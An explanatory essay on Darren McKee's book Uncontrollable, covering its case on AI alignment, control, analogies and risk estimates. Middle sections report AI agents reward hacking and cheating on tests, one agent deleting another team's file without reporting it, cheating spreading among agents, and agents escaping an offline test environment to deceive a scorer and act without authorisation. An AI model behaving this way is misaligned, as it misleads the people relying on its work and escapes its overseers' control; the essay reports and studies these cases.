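# Darren McKee's Uncontrollable and how it explains AI risk to general readers

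## Darren McKee, the book and the readers it was written for

*Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World*, by the Canadian policy adviser and podcast host Darren McKee, is a non-fiction book about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It came out in November 2023 and is about 350 pages long. It introduces people who know nothing about AI, and may have no science background, to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and what could prevent it.

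McKee (2023) gave the main argument in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*. AI capabilities are increasing rapidly, and people may not be able to fully align or control advanced systems, which creates risk. Given the great uncertainty about all of this, McKee argued, it is prudent to act now. The argument doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely, only on readers accepting that they can't rule it out and that preparation is slow. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), McKee told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that if the world takes ten or twenty years to organise itself around a problem, even a problem twenty years off needs attention today.

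One step in McKee's argument is less developed than the rest. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), recommends the book warmly but finds that McKee doesn't quite explain how misalignment leads to extinction. Relying on McKee alone, he would expect people to be safe and lead mediocre lives. McCluskey mostly forgives the omission, because few decisions in the near future depend on whether the outcome is extinction or mediocrity. That seems right for a policy maker, but a newcomer who has heard the word "extinction" and wants to know how it would happen has more reason to complain.

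### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across intellectual tasks. McKee often uses a weaker definition. McCluskey quotes two from the book, "more intelligent than most of us" and later a system that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". McCluskey calls these weaker than normal, but adds that McKee clearly has in mind something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world.

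The definition and the warning don't quite match, because a machine cleverer than most people is not obviously a danger to all of them. The second definition comes closer to supporting the warning, since no human is an expert at everything. McKee's remarks to Greenberg suggest he thinks the rest of the danger comes from the speed at which such a system works and the chance that it understands the world in ways people don't. The low bar is still a problem when the book turns to dates, because a system could meet the definition well before any system deserves the warning.

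At least one reader seems not to have absorbed either definition. The reviewer for The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper in Ottawa, introduced superintelligence with McKee's line that it "will likely be our final invention", and couldn't tell whether he meant humanity's greatest invention or humanity's end. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would do all further inventing itself.

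McKee defines alignment as whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and control as whether we can stop it if it doesn't. Some people in the field treat these as a single subject, and he told Greenberg that he separated them for ease of communication. The separation also helps the argument by showing that serious trouble requires both to fail. An aligned system would hardly need controlling, and a misaligned system that people could reliably stop would do limited damage. The trouble gets worse if capabilities grow too fast for anyone to fix either failure. McKee draws the hopeful conclusion that solving any one of the major problems would make the others much less urgent.

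Alignment and control overlap in the book. An AI that makes money for itself, copies itself or manipulates people is escaping control, yet McKee covers such power-seeking under alignment, next to accidents and misuse. Misuse fits the definition of alignment even less well, since a criminal's AI may do exactly what somebody wants, and whether that counts as misaligned depends on who "we" are. McKee recognizes this, and told Greenberg that there are several alignment problems. Even after someone solves the technical one, he said, someone must still decide whose values the system follows, and nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do that. The book raises the concentration of power but gives it no chapter of its own.

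### The gap and the intended reader

McKee told The Queen's Journal, in *Artificial intelligence is evolving; we aren't keeping up*, that he began writing because AI capabilities were developing quickly and the public knew little about it. In his announcement, he acknowledged that useful posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety already existed, but wrote that there was no up-to-date book entirely about AI safety for people with no exposure to the issue, including those with no science background.

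That claim depends on all of its qualifiers. In Writers N Authors' *Interview with Darren McKee about his new release, "Uncontrollable"*, McKee named two earlier books for general readers, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, as useful sources for his own. Both were published before ChatGPT, in 2017 and 2019, and both assume more of the reader than *Uncontrollable* does. McKee also warned that anyone already following AI safety would probably find little new in his book, and might do better to see it as something for friends, relatives or some policy makers.

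McKee wants the book to inform readers and to move them to act, mainly by pressing their elected representatives. On page 15, in a passage he reproduced in *Darren McKee's Shortform*, he tells readers that small groups of people largely decide how AI develops, and that if readers don't engage, "they will decide your future for you". This aim helps explain why he cared so much about readers with no background in science. Many influential people have none, as he pointed out in a later forum comment.

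McKee explained his choice of style in the same comment, while discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a later book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was writing for people who would read a non-fiction book about AI but had no background in science. He thought a book written more for science readers might lose these people, while a general but engaging book was unlikely to lose the science readers.

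McKee's claim is plausible, though he offers it as logic and doesn't cite a test. McCluskey's experience supports it. Nearly everything in *Uncontrollable* (2023) was familiar to him, but reading it still prompted him to re-examine questions he had neglected for years. However, one Goodreads reader who liked and recommended the book found the first few chapters rather slow. Those chapters explain things that readers comfortable with the subject may take for granted. General writing may not drive such readers away, but they do need patience to read it.

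### How the book is laid out

McKee and his reviewers describe the book as having three parts, starting with intelligence. The first chapter, which McKee told Greenberg "really isn't about AI at all", covers what human intelligence has already built, from recorded music to rockets, and how much of that earlier generations thought impossible. McKee wants readers to grasp that intelligence is powerful, that change can be very fast and that even the people closest to a technology misjudge it. Readers who accept this about the past can then consider a claim about future AI that sounds like science fiction without assuming it is impossible for that reason.

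The book also explains how AI systems work, with graphs that compare their progress with human performance on tasks such as reading handwriting. Two chapters cover alignment. The first is a basic introduction that uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics to show why simple rules don't work. The second covers the alignment problem as safety researchers understand it. Control has a separate chapter. McKee divided the material because a single chapter on all of it would have been too long. The book separately addresses objections that newcomers tend to raise, such as that people could switch the system off or keep it in a box.

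He also gave timelines and risk separate chapters, because people can agree about one and disagree about the other. Someone may expect highly capable AI soon and still doubt that it will do harm within five years. People who discuss the two as a single question won't see where they disagree.

The final part covers what society and individuals can do. McKee's policy proposals include investing heavily in safety research, auditing and evaluating powerful models, and imposing liability for the harm they cause. Individuals can talk to friends, support safety organisations and, most effectively in his view, press their political representatives. He presents the larger effort as a moonshot to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade.

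McCluskey thinks the measures fall well short of that ambition. They sound to him like ways to make people "think 10% more carefully" and then mostly carry on as usual. He also finds the comparison with the Apollo programme weak. Apollo employed rocket scientists who had proven their expertise, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on which approaches are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey then softens this criticism, because he thinks the section describes the leading safety plans almost accurately. If so, the problem is mainly the state of the field, although McKee could have been plainer about it in a book that promises a moonshot.

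Each chapter opens with a short overview and closes with "key messages", four to eight bullet points that restate the main ideas. McKee said he had seen something similar in *Life 3.0* and used the format because some readers pick up a book only from time to time, lose their place and forget things they had thought important. The Charlatan's reviewer found the result "unnecessarily repetitive at times" and blamed the key messages.

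Both can be right, because they have different readers in mind. Someone who finishes a chapter in one sitting meets its main points in the overview, in the text and again in the bullets, but someone who returns after three weeks needs at least one of those repetitions. McKee was writing for people who may never have met these ideas, so the repetition seems reasonable. Readers can skip the bullets in the printed book, though skipping is more awkward in the audiobook, which McKee reads himself.

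### Drafting for people outside the field

McKee began by imagining that he had never encountered the topic and asking what each word would mean to him. He told Greenberg that people who work on AI safety don't notice how much they have learned, so they talk in shortcuts. To avoid this, he listened to their discussions, identified the concept behind the concern, and explained it in general terms at the start of a chapter before applying it to AI. This works because many of the concepts, such as bad incentives, competition and uncertainty, are familiar to people at work and at home.

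McKee left out technical labels. The book never names the orthogonality thesis, for example, though it is a standard idea in the AI safety literature. The thesis is that a system of almost any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The book doesn't name conditional probability or Bayesian reasoning either. The ideas behind such terms can stay, tied to something the reader already knows. McKee looked for the most widely shared experiences he could find, such as food, music and childhood, and tried his examples on different people. He also had peers and acquaintances with no exposure to AI safety look at the text, and he called this very useful. He didn't tell Greenberg how many people took part or which examples they made him drop, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

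McKee also cut the passages, common in academic prose, in which an author lists what he is not saying. Most people, he observed, simply don't say the things they aren't saying. The book is easier to read without these passages, but they can prevent misreadings. Another Goodreads reviewer got the impression that McKee might choose to ban research on human-level AI unless someone could guarantee its safety, but admitted that this could be wrong. McKee's stated strategy was to argue for safe AI innovation and avoid arguing for a halt, and one sentence of the kind he cut might have made that clear.

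McKee mostly left philosophy out of the book. He told Greenberg that consciousness and the question of whether AIs "really" have goals are in it only "to say that they're not in the book". He gives consciousness about a paragraph, reasoning that a virus can do great harm without being conscious. Goals get a couple of paragraphs, since AI systems act as if they have them and that is enough for a book about harm. Greenberg had raised these questions because people so often get stuck on them in conversations about AI. Some readers would have been stuck too if the book had ignored them, but answering them properly would have taken another book, which McKee said he might write one day.

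The most technical passage explains how image generators work. McKee kept it because just telling readers that nobody fully understands these systems "doesn't really communicate the idea", and they need to see why. People write the learning algorithm, but the system does most of the learning itself, so even its makers can't say precisely why it gives a particular answer. This is probably where McKee's method works least well. The Goodreads reader who found the opening slow found chapters 8 and 9 very dense. The Charlatan's reviewer praised the book's explanations, but then wrongly wrote that an artificial neural network "imitates the body". Such a network is a program of adjustable numerical connections, loosely inspired by brain cells. One sentence in a student newspaper is weak evidence, but the reviewer was roughly the kind of reader McKee had in mind.

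### McKee's background and The Reality Check

McKee is not an AI researcher. Foresight Institute's profile *Darren McKee* lists master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration, and more than fifteen years of policy work in areas that include behavioural science and foresight, the practice of thinking through several plausible futures. He has also advised AIGS Canada, a network concerned with AI governance and safety. A reader commenting on Doppler's launch notice, *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, objected that McKee had no technical background in AI or any science-related field. The reader overlooked his psychology degree, but the objection about AI is fair, and it shows in the book, which relies more on expert judgement than on its own technical arguments. As an outsider, though, McKee is also less likely than a specialist to forget what general readers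 don't know.

McKee had long practice at explaining things to a general audience on The Reality Check, a weekly Canadian podcast that examines popular myths and dubious claims. The podcast grew out of a grassroots critical thinking group, according to its *About* page. McKee was already on it in June 2009, when the episode notes list him as covering the dangers of vaccines and Canada's "brain drain" (The Reality Check, 2009). He says he has since presented hundreds of topics there.

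McKee cites the podcast as experience in explaining complicated subjects to a wide audience, but he doesn't credit it with any particular technique, so its influence on the book has to be inferred. He does talk about AI the way a skeptic talks about faulty reasoning. In his conversation with Greenberg, he named the argument from personal incredulity, which moves from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't be so", and availability bias, the habit of judging how plausible something is by how readily it comes to mind. He also recommended humility about one's own beliefs. His psychology degree could explain the mention of availability bias, and he himself connected humility with foresight exercises, so the podcast is one likely influence among several.

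Skeptics generally use these tools against extraordinary claims, but McKee uses them against people who dismiss one. That is legitimate but limited, because showing that incredulity is a bad reason to reject a danger removes an objection without providing evidence that the danger is real. Availability bias also works in both directions. McKee told Greenberg that some people accept the threat from AI simply because they saw the *Terminator* films decades ago, and that others dismiss it as fiction for the same reason.

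## Everyday examples for intelligence, alignment and control

McKee explains each concept in general terms before applying it to AI, so he begins his main subjects with everyday activities. He uses baking cookies to introduce the power of intelligence, ordering pizza and tidying up to introduce alignment, and owning a smartphone to introduce control. Similarly, he uses weather forecasts and food poisoning to introduce probability and risk. He reasons that less familiar openings would reach fewer readers.

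Most of McKee's everyday examples explain ideas well, but a clear example doesn't necessarily give readers a reason to believe that the idea holds for AI. Whether an example also persuades depends on how closely it resembles AI, and none resembles it in every respect.

### Intelligence: cookies and four-year-olds

As far as anyone knows, no other species has ever done something as seemingly simple as baking cookies. McKee told Clearer Thinking that people worked out enough about the world to rearrange matter into cookies, cars and computers. A system with more insight might therefore discover things people have missed. He gave the example of Wi-Fi signals, which researchers recently learned to use to track people's positions and movements in a room. Nobody could protect themselves against this kind of tracking before somebody thought of it.

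The cookie example understates how much cookies depend on farming, ovens and trade, which many people developed over thousands of years. A brilliant person alone in a forest would not produce one. The example shows what intelligence can do with accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation, so it doesn't show that a clever machine would be powerful by itself. This objection is weaker for an AI trained on human writing, which starts with much of the knowledge but would still need tools such as the oven.

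The example is also easy to misread. The Charlatan's reviewer thought McKee used cookies to draw "a clear distinction between human intelligence and AI". McKee's point is nearly the opposite, that intelligence gave people their power over other species and that AI may become more intelligent than people. But his line compares people with every other "living thing", so a reader could take it as reassurance that AI lacks human abilities such as baking.

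McKee also asks readers to compare themselves with their four-year-old selves. He told Greenberg that the adult is, in a way, a superintelligence compared with the child, who couldn't have imagined what the adult would be able to do. People today may be just as unable to imagine what a superintelligent AI could do. This is perhaps his best example of a gap in ability, because every reader was once the less capable one.

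The example conveys the difference in capability but very little of the danger, because most people's memories of that gap are reassuring. Adults looked after them, and they grew up slowly into people who still cared about their own wellbeing. The example could convey more of the danger, since hardly anyone carries out the plans they made at four. McKee did mention to Greenberg that people's preferences change after childhood, but he was explaining why human values are hard to pin down and didn't suggest that an AI's aims might change as its abilities grow.

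### Alignment: the pizza and the drawer

McKee uses a pizza order to ask whose values an AI should follow. Four people want to order a pizza. One wants pepperoni, one wants no meat, one wants only cheese on half and one wants a Hawaiian, and they haven't agreed on a restaurant yet. The question gets harder when people disagree about ethics. McKee doesn't expect anyone to solve moral philosophy in the next few years. He hopes people can muddle through with more conversation and democratic discussion, but he wouldn't bet on it.

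Friends who disagree about pizza can order two or go home, but people who disagree about a very powerful AI may not have similar options. Everyone at the table also gets a say, whereas McKee complains that a few people at AI companies are deciding for everybody. The example also assumes that the restaurant will make what the customers ask for, but getting an AI to do what people ask is the technical half of the alignment problem.

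McKee illustrates the technical half with a host who is expecting guests. The host vacuums and dusts, runs out of time, and stuffs the remaining clutter into a drawer or closet. The aim was a clean home, but the guests will judge by what they can see, so the host improves that instead. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without achieving what the measure stood for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which tests AI systems on coding tasks, defines it similarly as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

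In AI, the problem often begins in training, when developers reward a model for results that score well. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including tricks the developers never intended. The US standards agency NIST says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

McKee's other example is a program that was told to play Tetris without losing. A player loses when the falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen. The program paused the game indefinitely, so it never lost. McKee thinks newcomers don't expect a machine to do something that seems so stupid, because they don't picture machines as lawyers looking for loopholes.

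McKee presents tidying as something we all do, so that readers will find it natural that AI does it too, but he presents the Tetris trick as something a person typically wouldn't do. The host knows that the closet is full, while nothing suggests that the Tetris program understood what a game is for. Newer systems look more like the host. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including a passage in which the model writes "Let's hack" as it settles on a shortcut. That doesn't establish that a model intends to deceive anyone, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such behaviour cheating without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

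### Tidying and the agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, now provide a test of McKee's claim that AI "does it too". In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are rough. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but imprecision of that size can't account for the gap between the best and worst models.

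AI models cheat too, though some hardly ever do and others do so more often than not. CyberScoop reports that researchers at AISI found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspected that training techniques were responsible. That fits McKee's explanation that bad incentives produce the behaviour. It is also more hopeful than the example sounds, because developers can change how they train a model.

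The example is roughly right about the effect of running out of time. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments in which three leading models played chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent. The models cheated less when they had a viable alternative, much as a host with another hour might actually put things away.

The example is less accurate about who gets fooled. The host wanted a clean home, did the tidying and fooled some guests, who lost nothing. When an agent cheats, the person fooled is usually the one who wanted the work done, and AISI warns that this can mislead users whenever success is hard to verify. A hired cleaner who shoves the owner's belongings into a closet would be a closer match. The host also only hid the clutter, while an agent can delete things other people need. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent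 had to tidy a store of software files shared by several teams to free up space. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Cheating can also spread between agents, which the example doesn't suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

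The habit carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. McKee's example of a harassed host suggests an isolated lapse, so his readers may underestimate what happens when many agents work together. He was writing in 2023, before this was a practical concern, and one more paragraph would be enough to extend the example to cover it.

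### Control: the phone and the internet

McKee introduces control with the example of the reader's phone. The reader chose it and uses it, which seems like a lot of control. He asks whether the reader could do without a phone, have one without accepting the user agreements, or use it without the internet. Doing without a phone is possible but requires large sacrifices, and the other two are not really possible. He expects AI to follow the same course. People will welcome it because it is useful and profitable, and by the time they want to back out, society will already be organized around it.

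In his review for Bayesian Investor, McCluskey largely agrees. He points out that consumers haven't tried to get full control even over their phones, and have left it to the manufacturers. He expects AI to be addictive, like a more extreme version of social media. He also gives a reason unrelated to convenience, that an army that keeps humans in the loop may react too slowly to compete with a more automated one. He thinks McKee's case isn't quite conclusive but is more than enough to create a presumption of danger.

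The phone example doesn't fit McKee's own definition of control as the ability to stop a system, though, because anyone can turn off a phone. Companies and other people's expectations have instead made it impractical for phone owners to live without one. A society can lose control of a technology this way, but that is a different problem from a machine that nobody can turn off.

The internet example comes closer. McKee uses it to answer newcomers who ask why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous AI. Commerce, hospitals and city services depend on the internet, so shutting it down would do enormous damage, and it has no off switch. If it had one, countries and businesses would have to agree on when to use it and then act quickly. The switch would also be an ideal target for terrorists, which is a reason not to build one. When Greenberg asked about technical obstacles, McKee added that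 the internet keeps working when one part fails, and that an advanced AI might similarly run on many servers in many countries.

Greenberg accepted that the comparison gives some intuition, but objected that it breaks down because AI agents are smart enough to subvert you on purpose, whereas the internet doesn't try to stay on. Later events support his distinction. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The following month, Chris Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

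McKee conceded that AI isn't quite like the internet or nuclear weapons. He called analogies "mental stepping stones" that help people start thinking. People can then look for where AI differs and where "we might have to be even more concerned".

This works as an answer to Greenberg, because if a network that doesn't resist is hard to switch off, one that resists should be harder. But the reasoning only covers differences that make AI more dangerous than the internet, and others make it less dangerous. The most capable models run in large data centres, and the company that owns a model can withdraw it, at least while nobody else has a copy. Customers can often replace one company's model with another's, which nobody can do with the internet. The internet is also easier to stop than McKee implies, since governments have cut off most access within their own borders, as Egypt's did in 2011.

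McKee has a partial answer. He told Greenberg that he was describing a situation some years away, when many more people would have access to powerful systems. That may well be right, but it is a claim about AI that he would have to defend with facts about AI. If every difference between AI and the internet counts as another reason to worry, no difference can count against the comparison. Newcomers can't be expected to notice this, so a teacher who uses comparisons as stepping stones should also point out the differences that make the danger look smaller.

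### Chess: losing without knowing how

McKee's chess example, unlike the internet one, involves an opponent. Greenberg had pointed out to him that anyone who describes a specific AI catastrophe will probably get the details wrong, which lets critics pick the story apart, but anyone who stays general gives people nothing to picture. McKee replied that if he played the world's best chess program, he would lose, even though he couldn't say how.

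The chess example is a good reply to people who refuse to worry until somebody tells them the exact sequence of events. McKee admitted that it doesn't fully satisfy everyone, and there are fair reasons for that. People know they would lose at chess because programs have been beating the best players for decades, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces under fixed rules, whereas humanity would start with the factories and the power stations. Above all, a chess program's task is to beat its opponent, so the example assumes that an AI would be working against people, which the argument about alignment has to establish.

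### Asimov's Three Laws as a test case

McKee first makes that argument in full in the chapter on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from stories of the 1940s. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. The writer Cal Newport also uses these stories in *Why Can't We Tame AI* to ask why it is so hard to make AI behave. The laws suit McKee's readers, who may know them from films and think that something like them would solve the problem.

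McKee says the laws "are not even remotely viable". He asks, for example, whether an AI that must not injure people could perform surgery, since removing a cancer requires cutting into the patient. "Do no harm" is a simple rule only for someone who already knows which injuries count as harm. A programmer who tried to write that knowledge down would need many exceptions and would miss some.

McCluskey thinks this worry is out of date. Around 2020 he too worried that people would have to program something like the Three Laws into AIs too limited to understand them. By January 2025, he wrote, AIs could understand the laws better than 90% of humans, and developers could still instil new goals in them, at least partly. He was fairly confident that current models had enough common sense to answer the surgery question wisely. He considers the laws problematic, but close enough to workable that people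 will be tempted to use them.

He is right about the surgery example. But a rule that a model understands can still fail if the model doesn't follow it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models cybersecurity tasks and told them plainly to solve the challenges legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions, but they kept cheating. Stricter instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%, from 33.0% without any such instruction. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the stricter instructions increased it. AISI's tests of five models also had clear rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

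These results support McKee's conclusion that simple rules don't work, but for a different reason from the one his surgery example gives. McCluskey had already raised this reason, writing that telling a model to obey the Three Laws sets up complicated interactions with the other pressures on its goals. He wasn't sure that companies would care enough to sort them out. He notes that McKee doesn't tackle this problem, possibly because there is little to say about it without getting more technical than McKee wanted. That may be a drawback of using everyday examples. Readers can easily picture a robot confused by surgery, but it is harder to explain why a model would understand an instruction and sometimes disregard it without describing how models are trained.

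McCluskey worries more about what would happen if an AI obeyed the First Law thoroughly. Because the law also forbids harm through inaction, the AI would have to move most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. It couldn't follow human orders until it had prevented all the harm it could, which might take a very long time. He thinks McKee explains this almost adequately, but he would rank obeying orders above avoiding harm.

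This also helps explain why McCluskey thought the step from misalignment to extinction was missing. An AI that follows the First Law too strictly keeps people alive, perhaps against their wishes. McCluskey describes the alternatives as AIs treating us like pets or as humans treated the Neanderthals. The Three Laws illustrate the first. McKee would have needed another example to make the second believable, one in which a system pursues a goal that doesn't include human safety and gains enough power that people can't stop it.

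## How the book presents uncertainty and probability

McKee's analogies of the stuffed closet and the internet with no off switch help readers picture how AI might get out of human control, but not how likely that is or how soon it might happen. He discusses likelihood and timing separately because people often disagree about only one of them.

Suppose an engineer thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A teacher puts those chances at 10% and 40%. Multiplying the probabilities gives both a 4% chance of catastrophe, but the engineer might change their mind after learning more about alignment, and the teacher after learning how quickly AI is improving. McKee told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that separating the two questions shows where people stand and "what evidence they may be open to".

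Greenberg goes further and starts with the danger. He asks people to imagine an AI that does some job as well as 99% of the people who do it, and to consider what would happen. He asks later whether such a system is ten years away or a thousand. He finds these conversations much more fruitful, probably because nobody can end them early by saying that such an AI is ages away.

### The weather forecast and food poisoning

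McKee introduces probability with the weather forecast, which he thinks is where the average person most often sees a number attached to a specific outcome. Anyone who has heard a forecast of an 80% chance of rain already knows that a forecast can be useful without being certain, and that one dry afternoon doesn't make it wrong.

The weather example is less helpful for judging how far to trust the number. Meteorologists make forecasts every day, so they can check how often it rained on days when they gave an 80% chance, but nobody can do that for human extinction. McKee pointed out to Greenberg that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, whereas advanced AI has never existed. With AI, he said, "everyone is kind of guessing", though he thinks some guesses are better than others.

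McKee uses food poisoning to explain that risk depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. People throw away chicken that smells odd even if it is probably safe, because replacing dinner is better than a night of vomiting. He argues for acting on AI in the same way, since a disaster would be much worse than the effort needed to avoid it.

The comparison is weakest on the downside of caution. Throwing away the chicken wastes a few dollars, but slowing down AI could delay treatments for people who are already ill. In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey points out that even a 1% chance of AI adding centuries to human lives could be worth a lot to someone who expects to die in a few years. The example also understates the danger of AI, since people usually recover from food poisoning and are more careful the next time.

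### Combining signals that may all be wrong

Since nobody has a reliable forecast, McKee combines several signals. He uses expert surveys, such as Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, and the AI Index, an annual report on the field. He also considers the views of leading figures, including those who aren't worried, and forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. He told Greenberg that in late 2023, Metaculus forecasts put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, at 2030 or earlier. He warned that none of these signals is definitive and that "there's a lot of wiggle room" in combining them.

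Combining signals works best when they are wrong for different reasons. These three signals overlap, because forecasters on Metaculus can read the surveys, and the researchers surveyed hear what the leading figures say. Agreement among all three may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

Forecasts can also change quickly. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* about a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a stricter standard than some definitions of AGI, so the date isn't directly comparable with 2030. Still, a reader who sees only the latest forecast won't learn how much forecasts change.

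Grace herself has encouraged people to rely less on other people's numbers. Her talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023) was mostly a guide to making one's own estimate, and the most common feedback was that it helped people think about the question themselves instead of deferring. McKee's approach is easier for newcomers, who have little to build an estimate from. But it doesn't help much when the experts are far apart, because averaging their estimates can produce a number that none of them believes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% as the estimate of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who endorsed McKee's book, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

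### Where the 10 percent comes from

The book's best-known number is probably the "10 percent chance… [of] human extinction" that The Charlatan's review quotes from the chapter "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity". The reviewer adds that this applies if people ignore risk assessments backed by AI experts, but then treats the number as a fact when asking whether a 10% chance of elimination is worth the benefits.

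McKee relies on Grace's surveys, whose figures are probably best read as summaries of opinion. In the 2022 edition, the median answer was 10% when people were asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A broader question, about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, had a median of 5%. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because a broader danger can't be less likely than one of its parts. But different people answered the two questions, and many answers were close to 5% or 10%, so small differences between the groups could move the median from one to the other.

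*Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk*, a draft posted for comment, also cited an estimate of about 10%, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for the chance of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years. A commenter advised against using the estimate because the 80,000 Hours article was old. Grace's next survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, again found a median of 5% on the broader of her two questions.

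Estimates from 2026 are similar in size but cover different outcomes. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction.

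| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey, control question (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because humans can't control AI | No deadline | 10% |
| 2022 survey, general question (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No deadline | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Severe, even existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 10% |
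| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | No deadline | 10–25% |
| Peter McCluskey | Extinction | This century | 12% |

Hubinger's estimate is numerically close to McCluskey's but much more alarming, because it covers only ten years. McCluskey's estimate had been 15% before he read *Uncontrollable*. The book prompted him to reconsider alignment in light of newer evidence about how AIs work, and he became slightly less worried about extinction and more worried about a safe but disappointing future. McKee presumably didn't intend this, but it is a reasonable response to a book about uncertainty.

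### Ten years, or perhaps thirty

McKee's dates are less precise than the 10%. McCluskey reports that early in the book McKee predicts superintelligence in 10 years. Later, after defining it as expert-level ability at any intellectual task, McKee says it might take 10 years or 30. McCluskey finds this somewhat appropriate, because experts are about that uncertain. It would still have been better to give the range at the start, since some readers won't reach the correction.

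In January 2024, on the London Futurists podcast episode *What is your p(doom)?* (2024), McKee gave a date by which he thought superintelligence was 50% likely and his "p(doom)", the probability that it proves catastrophic. The episode's written description mentions both estimates but doesn't give the numbers.

Counting from the book's publication, 10 to 30 years means 2033 to 2053. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That threshold is fairly close to McKee's expert-level definition. Assuming it is reached this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are within McKee's range but much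 later than his opening prediction.

The panel answered in April and May, and AI has improved quickly since then, so its predicted dates may already be too late. People at AI companies generally expect earlier dates. McCluskey noted in January 2025 that the leading companies sounded increasingly confident of reaching superintelligence within five years, and wondered whether they knew more than other experts or had simply attracted optimists, though both could be true.

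### Predictions that failed

McKee tells stories about failed predictions to make readers less sure of their own. In one, it is December 2019 and the reader is reading *The World in 2020*, The Economist's preview of the coming year. Its professional analysts cover the political, economic and technological events they expect, but according to McKee, they don't mention a pandemic.

The analysts' mistake was smaller than this memorable story makes it sound. If a pandemic on that scale comes once every fifty years, an annual preview that never predicts one will be right in forty-nine years out of fifty. And McKee told Greenberg that epidemiologists had been saying for years that another pandemic would come eventually. They just couldn't give the year. Their example is arguably a better lesson for AI than the story of everyone being caught off guard, because it shows that a warning can be right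 and useful without a date.

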